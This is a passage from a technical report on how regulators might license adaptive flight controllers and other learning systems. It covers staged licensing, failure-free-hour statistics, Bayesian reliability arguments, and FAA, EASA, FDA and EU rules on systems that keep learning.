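Bosworth argues in favor of adaptive systems. He calls the accidents survivable and says that an adaptive system could reduce the skill and luck a crew needs. The better aircraft that Rushby prefers would not help crews flying existing ones. Rushby acknowledges elsewhere that the hurdle may be lower for a system that activates only when the aircraft is otherwise doomed, though entry into that mode would then be an extreme concern. Rushby's argument is strongest against claims about arbitrary damage. It does not rule out a system for a short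 list of failures, each with a measurable effect and a trigger that developers can test.

He prefers to use adaptive control for more ordinary purposes. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of gains for different speeds, heights and weights, and developers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. In a Simplex arrangement, fewer sets would be enough because the conventional controllers would only have to keep the aircraft safe, not perform well. Suppose the elevator's effect c varies from 0.4 in slow flight to 1.2 in fast flight. A single gain of 1 then leaves at most 60 percent of the error after each step. The response is sluggish in slow flight but stable at every speed, and an adaptive controller could provide a quicker response inside the envelope. It could also find the most efficient trim, the steady setting of the control surfaces, for each individual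 aircraft.

The envelope suits this use because the aircraft is healthy. The fallback controller can therefore always fly it, and a false alarm does little harm. Rushby expects the crude controllers to cost less to develop and certify than the traditional ones, but he gives no figures. The saving would also depend on how regulators treated the adaptive part. If they followed Brat and Pai and required full assurance for it too, the developer might spend more on the learning software than it saved on the gain tables.

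## Licensing a system on its demonstrated performance

An adaptive system can be licensed much like a trainee pilot or driver. An examiner tests it, it operates under supervision for a while, and the authority widens its privileges as its record grows. The other main system-level approaches, which are stability proofs, limits on learning and runtime monitors, instead require developers to state in advance what the system must guarantee.

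Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) worked out such a scheme for military systems, including those that learn, in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, a month before the FAA published the study by Wilkinson and colleagues.

### What a licence would cover

Under this scheme, a licence permits a system to carry out certain missions in certain environments, with a stated division of work between people and machine. To grant one, the authority needs enough assurance for the purpose, not proof beyond all doubt that the system is dependable.

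Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes. Strong wind pushes it off course and spoils its estimates of its own speed, so it is most likely to hit something where there are trees or buildings. The authority could first license it for light winds over flat ground, then separately for stronger winds or for obstacles, and finally for both together. If the first licence is useful, the drone can enter service and collect evidence for the next.

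Each licence is based on a set of dependability cases, which are safety cases extended to other goals such as security and effectiveness. The evidence can include proofs, test results, earlier certificates for related claims and the system's record in similar conditions. It might even include the developer's track record.

Tate and colleagues propose judging behaviour with normative oracles, which combine a standard of good behaviour, a way of comparing the system with that standard, and a score. Using a normative oracle does not require knowing the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck in rough terrain, even though choosing a path through that terrain is hard.

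A system that learns would need new tests periodically, after certain events, or both. If a monitor found a growing mismatch between the system's decisions and the oracle's, the authority could recall that unit. After the new tests, the authority might widen or narrow the unit's licence. If it narrowed the licence, the operator might be able to reset the unit to the state in which it entered service.

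Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for combining licences for separate modules into one for the whole system, or for designing efficient tests. A change in requirements can undermine existing licences, and the oracles can contain mistakes. Tate and colleagues judged progress in testing and verification "insufficient to support fielding of autonomous systems that have learning capability". In a companion volume, they add that an adversary could teach a system bad habits when little is at stake and exploit them later.

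There were also organisational obstacles. The Institute for Defense Analyses reported that the defence bodies that certify safety were not well integrated into system development, and expected changing this to be a major cultural challenge.

### Is an adaptive system enough like a pilot?

The argument for licensing machines in this way is an analogy with four premises.

Premise 1: Authorities license pilots on tests and experience, without examining how their brains work.

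Premise 2: A pilot's performance in the tests is good evidence of how that pilot will handle situations outside them.

Premise 3: What a pilot learns after the tests usually makes that pilot safer, or at least no more dangerous.

Premise 4: Adaptive systems resemble pilots in both respects.

Conclusion: Authorities can license adaptive systems on tests and experience too.

*How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece in Aviation Week, points out that nobody records a pilot's brain activity during a check ride (a test flight with an examiner), and that nobody could interpret the readings anyway.

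But a pilot's licence is only half of the approval. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that US naval officials clear an aircraft on the understanding that a qualified pilot will fly it. Clearing the aircraft is an engineering process, whereas qualifying the pilot depends largely on trusting their decisions when something goes wrong. An adaptive flight controller falls under the engineering process. The comparison with a pilot's licence better fits software that takes over a pilot's decisions, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect to see in unmanned aircraft.

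The analogy is weakest when test results are extended to untested situations. An examiner who watches a pilot land well in a moderate crosswind can infer a good deal about how the pilot would handle a slightly stronger one. The examiner can also assume that the pilot sees obstacles, understands that the ground is solid and wants to survive, because nearly all people do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that an AI driver that passes the standard driving test has none of the cognitive properties that examiners take for granted in a person. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes a similar point about professional exams. A candidate for a medical licence has usually had years of training that a language model with the same score lacks.

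The one-variable controller used earlier shows how badly such an inference can fail. Suppose the learning rate is 10, θ is 0 and the control signal reaches the elevator 50 milliseconds late. At a command of 1 degree per second, the loop tolerates a delay of 175 milliseconds, so the controller passes its test. At 2 degrees per second, it tolerates only 48 milliseconds, and the aircraft becomes unstable. An examiner would not expect a pilot who pitches the nose smoothly at one rate to lose control at twice that rate.

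Some inferences do hold for machines. In the earlier pitch model, a test at one gain covered every gain from 0.5 to 2.0, because engineers knew how fast the response could change with the gain. But that inference rested on the mathematical model, not on a resemblance to other machines that had passed the same test. Without such a model, an examiner knows little about how a machine will behave outside the tested situations.

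Another problem is that a system can get worse as it keeps learning after the test, just as pilots can pick up bad habits. A steady disturbance made the one-variable controller less and less tolerant of delay, but its tracking error shrank, so an examiner who scored only tracking would have rated it higher after eight hours of drift than at the start.

### The failure-free hours

Certifiers often want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a controller fails at exactly that rate. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

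e^(−n/1,000,000,000)

To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower, the developer needs a failure-free run so long that a controller at the limit would complete it only 5 percent of the time. That gives

n = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to accumulate the required hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 342 years. If a single failure occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the developer changed nothing in response.

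Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a slightly different target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if the test stops at the first failure, its expected length is 1.1 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

They also considered whether developers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

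These figures also apply to ordinary software, which regulators approve on evidence about its design and development rather than on a measured failure rate. The calculation therefore shows that an operating record cannot replace that evidence when the target is this strict, not that adaptive systems are unsafe.

A developer might propose matching human pilots instead, since trainees don't have to fly 3 billion hours either. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* notes that pilots' abilities vary widely, which leaves this standard unclear. It would also be the wrong standard for a flight controller, because even the best pilot depends on the controller to move the elevator correctly.

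### When learning makes the record obsolete

The fleet calculation assumes that the 1,000 aircraft are copies of one system. If each aircraft learns from its own flights, they become different systems, and a year of safe flying by one is weaker evidence that the others are safe.

A single aircraft's record can also stop being good evidence of its safety. In the drift example, the controller tolerated a delay of 115 milliseconds after one hour but only 65 after eight. With an actual delay of 100 milliseconds, a million one-hour flights, each from a fresh start, would reveal no problem, yet the aircraft would become unstable during an eight-hour flight. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each time of interest.

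*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. For machine-learning components, it describes data from earlier versions as probably unusable, because nobody can explain what has changed inside the model. By that standard, a controller that updates its gains 50 times a second becomes a new version with each update.

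Retesting after each change works if the system learns slowly. A drone could collect data for a month, update its parameters on the ground and be retested before the next flight. Its parameters would be frozen between updates. The example flight controller can't be retested this way because it has to learn new gains within seconds of a failure.

A better remedy for that controller may be to license the learning process instead of the learned values. If the controller resets to the same starting values before every flight, each flight is a new trial of the same process, and earlier flights remain relevant as long as the conditions are similar. However, the reset erases whatever the controller has learned about that particular aircraft. It would also stop drift from carrying over between flights, though drift could still build up during a long flight.

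### What prior evidence can add

The calculation of 3 billion hours leaves out everything the developer knew before testing. Bayesian methods combine that prior knowledge with the test record, but the result can depend heavily on what the assessor assumes at the start.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then uses the least favourable starting assumption compatible with that belief. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used it to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

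With no prior belief, the standard calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million. One who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million, so prior beliefs can increase the required mileage as well as reduce it.

When no failures occur, their formula simplifies to approximately

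n = ln(19(1 − q)/q)/(p − g)

where p is the failure rate to demonstrate, g is the stricter engineering goal, and q is the confidence before testing that the system meets the goal. For a flight controller, p could be one failure in a billion hours and g one in 100 billion:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.2 billion | 593 years |
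| 50 percent | 3.0 billion | 340 years |
| 90 percent | 755 million | 86 years |
| 94 percent | 195 million | 22 years |

At 95 percent, the developer would need no test hours. In every case that is close to practical, most of the confidence in the system comes from the prior evidence.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing such confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved to be free of safety faults. Civil aviation has no such history for adaptive flight controllers. The developer would have to rely on proofs and monitors instead, so the Bayesian reply still depends on stated characteristics.

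The statistical model matters too, because flights are not independent trials if one failure makes another more likely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that an assessor who allows for this dependence may eventually lose confidence as failure-free tests accumulate. Such dependence is a real possibility with a controller whose learned values persist from one flight to the next.

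Recent work extends these methods to systems that change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies how far safe operation in one setting supports a claim about an easier one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent, but further evidence from the old setting adds little. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that other researchers let a claim carry over when the vehicle itself changes, if the assessor has reason to believe that the change was an improvement. If the controller can learn from noise, the assessor needs evidence for that belief.

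### Starting with less risk

Licensing looks much more practical when the permitted failure rate is higher. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, estimates that about 200 days of testing can show, with 99 percent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, given strong prior confidence, a vehicle inspecting offshore rigs might need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles.

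A developer could therefore start with an unoccupied aircraft over empty land and use its record to justify more demanding operations. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept some uncertainty at deployment if the expected safety is acceptable and feedback from operation will quickly reduce the uncertainty.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) formalizes the idea of staged privileges. Strigini (2025) illustrates how a small doubt about a certificate can dominate the risk. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost entirely because of the bad models.

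Safe flights reduce that risk, and restricting the size of the next stage can limit it. Suppose the assessors are 90 percent sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, but think there may be one that causes accidents at some unknown, constant rate. The next stage is most dangerous if that rate is low enough that the earlier flights could plausibly all have been safe, but high enough that an accident could plausibly happen soon. Even at that rate, if the next stage doubles the total number of flights, the chance of an accident during it is at most about 2.6 percent, however many safe flights came before. If it adds only a tenth, the chance is at most about 0.4 percent.

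The first stage has no record to rely on, so its risk could be as high as 10 percent, which is an argument for flying it without passengers. The assessors' average risk per flight falls to one in a billion after about 40 million safe flights. That is far fewer than the hours in the table, because the assessors allowed for the possibility that the controller has no faults and required a low average risk instead of 95 percent confidence. But the result assumes a constant rate, and continued learning could change the rate at any stage.

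Simulation can supply operating hours quickly and include very rare failures, but it cannot cover every combination of learned values. Its main weakness here is that running more hours doesn't average out errors in the simulator. If the simulated elevator is weaker than the real one, that error will be present in every simulated hour.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. That may be true of public trust, but an exam could win it without giving good evidence of how a system would perform in untested situations.

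A more modest use of an exam is to screen out bad systems, since failing an easy test is informative even if passing it is weak evidence of safety. Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an expert named Liu has proposed a basic competency test, which any company ready for large-scale deployment should pass easily. Europe and China already have third-party tests, whereas the US relies on companies to certify themselves.

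Military guidance has moved towards gathering evidence in stages. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing repeatedly and accumulating evidence as the system develops. It also warns that it is unknown how AI components will perform in untested scenarios.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) has the clearest rules for changing privileges. It proposes granting an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) autonomy one skill at a time. After an observation period, promotion requires evidence of competence and a person's authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. This difference makes sense for software that handles documents, but in an aircraft, automatic demotion is safe only if the fallback controller can fly the aircraft at that moment.

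*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) tests how to approve learned controllers after a limited number of trial landings. It finds that raw success rates can lead to overconfidence near the approval threshold. For example, suppose approval requires a true success rate above 90 percent and a controller lands successfully in 19 of 20 trials. Its raw success rate is 95 percent, but if every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it meets the requirement is only 64 percent. With 190 successes in 200 trials, the raw rate is the same, but the probability rises to about 99 percent.

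These are proposals, guidance and experiments, not approvals, and they tend to favour continued assessment over a single exam. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers a one-time assessment before deployment a poor basis for certifying a changing system, and proposes assurance cases in which evidence from operation can strengthen or overturn a claim.

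### Combining licences with stated characteristics

Unlike an operating record, a proof about a characteristic can cover learned values that the aircraft has never used. But the proof depends on assumptions about the aircraft, and a flight can reveal a false assumption that nobody thought to question. Flights can also show whether the system is useful, which a stability proof would not. In NASA's F/A-18 tests, one adaptive controller greatly reduced the tracking error without improving the pilots' ratings.

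The two approaches work better together, because a limit on learning can keep evidence from earlier flights relevant. In the pitch example, engineers proved that every gain from 0.5 to 2.0 was safe as long as the elevator's effect c was at most 0.8. The assumption about c stays the same even if the gain changes on every flight, so each flight in new conditions tests it again. Tate and colleagues start from licensing and reach a similar position, since they expect most licences for learning systems to limit how much the system may learn.

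Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple safety subsystem that does not learn prevents most of a car's accidents, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learning part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new behaviour in the learning part also changes the situations the safety subsystem has to handle.

This division greatly reduces the testing needed for the Simplex arrangement described earlier. In that example, the monitor and fallback controller were allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and the adaptive controller to reach the boundary at most once in 100,000 hours. To show this at 95 percent confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 takeovers without a failure and 300,000 hours in which the aircraft never reaches the boundary. A fleet of 100 could fly those hours in about four months. Shared causes of failure would still undermine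 the calculation, as would learning that made the aircraft reach the boundary more often.

Most of the takeovers can be done in simulation and on the ground, with flights to check that the results agree. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to continue the process in service. The developer starts with the reliability that tests established for each safety barrier, updates it after each success or failure, and recalculates the risk for the whole system.

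A regulator could then license the example controller in stages. It might first let the controller learn in the background, next let it use a narrow range of gains on a healthy aircraft, and later allow the full range with simulated failures. Each stage would need a proof that covers the permitted gains and a performance record from the previous stage.

Operating experience would still provide very little evidence for the last stage, real damage in service. If such damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would experience it less than once a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the controller handles such damage at least 99 percent of the time would require 299 successes in a row, which would take the fleet about 340 years to accumulate.

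## How regulators treat systems that keep learning

Licensing an adaptive controller in stages would require a regulator to approve a system that keeps changing. As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has an established way to do this. Both are still working out how to approve systems that stop learning before they enter service. US rules on medical devices and EU laws on AI and machinery leave more room for later changes.

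A regulator can take one of three approaches, illustrated here with the example controller's learned pitch gain:

- Admit only frozen systems. The regulator examines the controller with a gain of, say, 1.3, and the controller must keep that gain. A gain of 1.4 makes it a new version, which the developer has to verify again.
- Approve a range of changes in advance. Before service, the developer and the regulator agree on which gains the controller may use, or on how the developer will test each new one.
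- Judge the changing system by its behaviour. The regulator lets the gain change and relies on monitoring, repeated tests and the power to withdraw its approval.

### The FAA: learned and learning AI

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI, like the fuel gauge with its fixed weights, is static in operation, while learning AI, like the example controller, keeps changing. Developers can assure learned AI before it enters service and again for every update. The FAA considers this impossible for learning AI, so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

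The FAA worries that a learning system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance, or may learn something inaccurate or too specific to apply elsewhere. It does not ban such systems, but it gives lower priority to methods for assuring them and wants more research before focused work begins. In 2024 it expected that they would remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. For learned AI in highly critical systems, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years.

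The FAA also says that learning systems may need new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring or recurrent certification. This comes closest to judging a system by its behaviour. It fits poorly with Wilkinson and colleagues' conclusion that no major change is necessary, but the two positions may be compatible, because Wilkinson and colleagues were considering a controller with tightly limited learning, whereas the FAA is writing about learning AI in general. If a proof covers every gain the controller may use, recurrent certification would mainly check the proof's assumptions about the aircraft.

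The FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they prescribe results. It finds the software guidance inadequate, partly because nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights to the aircraft's requirements. To avoid this problem, the FAA is exploring the use of three Overarching Properties. It considers one of them, innocuity (the absence of unacceptable side effects), the hardest to show for AI.

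The roadmap's principle "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human" also bears on proposals for adaptive control. The FAA assigns responsibility to the designer and fears that human-centred language blurs this. A regulator that takes this view is unlikely to license a controller by analogy with a pilot, although it could still use flight records as evidence.

The FAA also asks why, in runtime assurance, a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance should serve only as a backup. In the Simplex arrangement, the fallback controller flies safely but less well than the adaptive controller. This justifies keeping it as a backup only if the adaptive controller brings a real benefit. If a developer cannot show one, it would be simpler to let the fallback controller fly all the time.

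### EASA: no learning in operation

EASA began with general guidance, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call these strategies "standards first" and "applications first". They work for Airbus Helicopters, Leonardo Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as likely applicants for certification.

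EASA's central idea is learning assurance, the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must perform as required, cope with disturbances, and work on data it has not seen. In EASA's concept papers, which guide early applicants, training takes place on the ground and the aircraft carries a fixed model. This model is under configuration control, meaning that the developer records exactly which version is in use.

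Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only systems trained offline by supervised learning. It will also refuse AI components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, A and B. The example controller would meet neither condition, because it learns in flight and its failure could cause the crew to lose control.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to part of the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Excluding learning in service is therefore EASA's stated policy, but not yet a binding rule of this framework.

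In comments for *Navigating the Runway*, by the trade publisher Halldale, EASA says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must train offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. EASA describes the restriction as a deliberate way to let innovation develop within manageable limits, and monitoring in service is meant to reveal any loss of performance. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120mAGL, a draft clause on scope excludes online learning, as well as systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

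EASA also sorts AI by the role of the human. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them under supervision, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The levels do not depend on whether the system learns. A fuel gauge that recalibrated itself in flight could be Level 1, and a frozen network that flew an aircraft alone would be Level 3.

The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. Reinforcement learning does not require learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller in a simulator and then freeze it. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in service, so there is no reason to think that the policy has changed.

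The UK CAA has a special condition for systems based on machine learning. In it, the CAA describes the current specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for such systems, even though they, like the FAA's rules, mostly prescribe results. The CAA and FAA may disagree mainly about where to put the additional requirements, since the FAA also agrees on tailored criteria for each project.

### The industry standard and a first project

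Both regulators plan to rely on industry standards. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is developing one, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The FAA describes it as a standard for learned AI, so it does not cover learning in service. In 2024 the FAA gave the standard's completion date as "TBD", and Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing no later than 2025, still described the industry standards as under development.

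Industry also contributed to the restriction to frozen systems. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) report in *AFE 87* on a joint project by aircraft manufacturers, equipment suppliers, the FAA and NASA. The participants concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after entering service.

In one of the first projects under the FAA's approach, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so an error has minor consequences and the software needs only level D, the lowest level that still carries assurance objectives. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its data collection and training, and its test results. The FAA then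 approved an issue paper, which records how a particular project may show compliance. Collins now has an agreed way to certify a frozen network for a minor function, which is very different from certifying a controller that learns to move the elevator.

### Has anyone certified an adaptive flight controller?

NASA sources reported in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive system (Jacklin), and in January 2018 that no adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace (Nguyen).

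There is almost certainly still no certified adaptive flight controller in US or European airliners, but this is an inference from the regulators' recent plans. The FAA placed learning systems at the discovery stage in 2024, which it is unlikely to have done if it had already certified one that moved an aircraft's control surfaces. EASA's policy makes a European approval equally unlikely. An authority elsewhere may have certified such a controller, and a manufacturer might have described a simple adaptive function as ordinary control software.

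Nguyen attributes the lack of approvals to five gaps described in Jacklin's work: requirements, stability proofs, monitoring tools, a certification plan and benchmark simulations. DO-178C lets developers earn credit for accurate simulations, but adaptive control has no standard set of test cases. One developer might simulate a frozen tail surface in calm air, while another simulates a loss of damping in turbulence. A regulator could not compare the two controllers from these results, or easily tell whether either simulation was demanding enough.

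This gap looks easier to close than the others because researchers could agree on an aircraft model, a list of failures and a set of pilot commands without solving any open mathematical problem. But developers would tune their controllers to a fixed list, much as the F-15 team had to tune its networks to known failures. To limit this, a regulator could keep some cases secret.

It is also unclear whether new rules for AI would cover a classical adaptive controller. The FAA defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes estimates, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The one-variable controller estimates θ and acts on the estimate, so it seems to fit this definition, but many ordinary autopilots would fit it too. A developer might persuade the FAA to treat the controller as a conventional control law. DO-178C would then apply without any special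 guidance on learning, and the gaps that Jacklin identified would remain.

### Where freezing stops making sense as a category

A developer could also satisfy a rule against learning in service and still build an adaptive controller. Suppose a neural network receives the last ten seconds of measurements as well as the current ones. Engineers train it in a simulator on thousands of kinds of damage, until it can infer from those measurements how the aircraft is responding and adjust its commands. They then freeze every weight before the network enters service, so the FAA would presumably class it as learned AI. Yet its response to a stick movement would depend on the aircraft's recent history, just as an adaptive controller's does.

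The same ambiguity exists in the one-variable controller, whose rules never change. The controller learns in flight if its estimate θ̂ is classed as a learned parameter, but the program is frozen if θ̂ is classed as an internal state, like the accumulated error in an ordinary PI controller. The aircraft behaves the same under either description and is equally exposed to the drift that a steady disturbance causes.

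Regulators could avoid the ambiguity by specifying how much a system's response to a command may depend on the system's history, whatever the developer calls its internal quantities. This requirement on the behaviour of the whole system would cover the network with ten seconds of memory, the adaptive controller and the PI controller. The PI controller would pass easily because engineers can calculate its margins.

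### Predetermined change control plans

Medical devices are the best-developed example of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer in the US normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception that lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without another submission.

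The FDA explained how this works for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update.
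- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, software that guides a heart scan could not become software that diagnoses lung disease under the same plan.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a product with a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The software tells a person with little training in ultrasound how to move the probe to obtain usable images of the heart. The FDA cited the plan when it reviewed its AI policy in 2021. Congress had not yet passed the 2022 law when the FDA authorised the product, so the FDA accepted the plan under its older powers.

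Suppose a plan for software of this kind lets the manufacturer retrain the same network every year on more images. The protocol requires each new version to produce usable images in at least 90 percent of 500 test scans, and in at least 85 percent for every group of patients. If a retrained version reaches 93 percent overall but only 80 percent in patients with obesity, the manufacturer may not release it. To lower the 85 percent limit, the manufacturer must go back to the FDA.

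If the criteria allow each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than its predecessor, ten updates could lower performance from 95 to 90 percent even though each one met the criteria. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first authorised prevents this.

Under the guidance, manufacturers also state whether they will make changes manually or the software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same changes or each will adapt to its hospital or patients. The FDA therefore does not rule out learning in service, but usually the manufacturer tests a new frozen version before anyone uses it.

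There is no time to run such a test on the example controller, so its plan would have to approve a range of values instead of a retraining procedure. The description would list the gains from 0.5 to 2.0, the protocol would consist of the range check and the runtime monitor, and the impact assessment would rest on the proof that every permitted gain is safe. Aviation could use the same form of plan, but the evidence would have to come from analysis before flight, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend.

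### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines AI systems to include those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Two of its provisions deal with learning in service.

If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose an airport's screening software selects 2 percent of bags for a search and learns only from the searched bags. If it wrongly rates a certain type of bag as safe, nobody searches that type, and the software never receives the data that would correct it. The developers could break the loop by adding a random sample of bags to the searches.

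A flight controller has a related problem because its own commands determine which measurements it learns from. In the gust example, the estimate of θ stopped improving because the controller had already steadied the aircraft. But the Act's wording about biased outputs does not fit this case well and does not mention stability or convergence.

Under Article 43, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This works much like the FDA's plans, though the Act gives less detail on how to test a change.

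Most of these duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it makes aviation rules, and EASA wrote its proposal in response to that section. The section includes the provision on feedback loops but not the one on changes fixed in advance. The Act therefore does not oblige EASA to accept such changes, and EASA's exclusion of learning in operation does not contradict the Act.

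The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to the approach of Wilkinson and colleagues. It covers machines such as industrial robots and requires an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also stay within its defined task and space.

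The manufacturer of a robot arm that learns faster ways to stack boxes might fix a maximum speed of 0.25 metres per second near people. The arm could learn any path that kept to this limit. An assessor would check the limit and the mechanism that enforces it, but would not need to approve each new path.

### The case for and against freezing

When a system is frozen, its tests, its safety case and the whole fleet's operating record all refer to the same version. After an accident, investigators can run the exact software that was on board. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that after a failure, people must be able to examine how an AI system produced its outputs. It considers systems unsuitable if they cannot be tracked.

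A learning controller could meet part of this demand by recording its learned values. Ten gains of four bytes each, stored 50 times a second, take up 7.2 megabytes an hour. At the same precision and rate, a network with ten million changing weights would produce 7.2 terabytes an hour, so the need for a record is another reason to keep the number of learned values small.

A frozen system cannot adapt when conditions change, which is the usual argument against freezing. Suppose ageing makes an aircraft's fuel sensors read 0.5 percent higher each year. After six years, a frozen gauge would show about 10,300 kilograms when the tanks held 10,000. But a conventional gauge with a fixed table would make the same error, and airlines already handle such changes by inspecting and recalibrating equipment. EASA asks how developers will detect and manage falling performance and changes in the data after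 deployment, so they are expected to monitor frozen systems too.

Retraining carries risk because an update can improve average performance while making rare cases worse. Suppose the old version of the gauge gives a bad reading in 40 of 2,000 test cases and the new one in 20. If 20 of those 2,000 cases involve an unusual nose-high attitude, and bad readings there rise from one to five, the new version is better overall but five times as likely to give a bad reading in that attitude. Frequent updates also make it more likely that a harmful one is released. If a test wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful updates, a developer who submitted one harmful update a month would have a 46 percent chance of releasing at least one within a year.

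When the environment changes slowly, freezing the system and releasing occasional, well-tested updates seems the better policy. The developer can keep up with the changes, and the regulator always knows which version is flying. Learning in service would have to offer a considerable benefit to justify giving this up.

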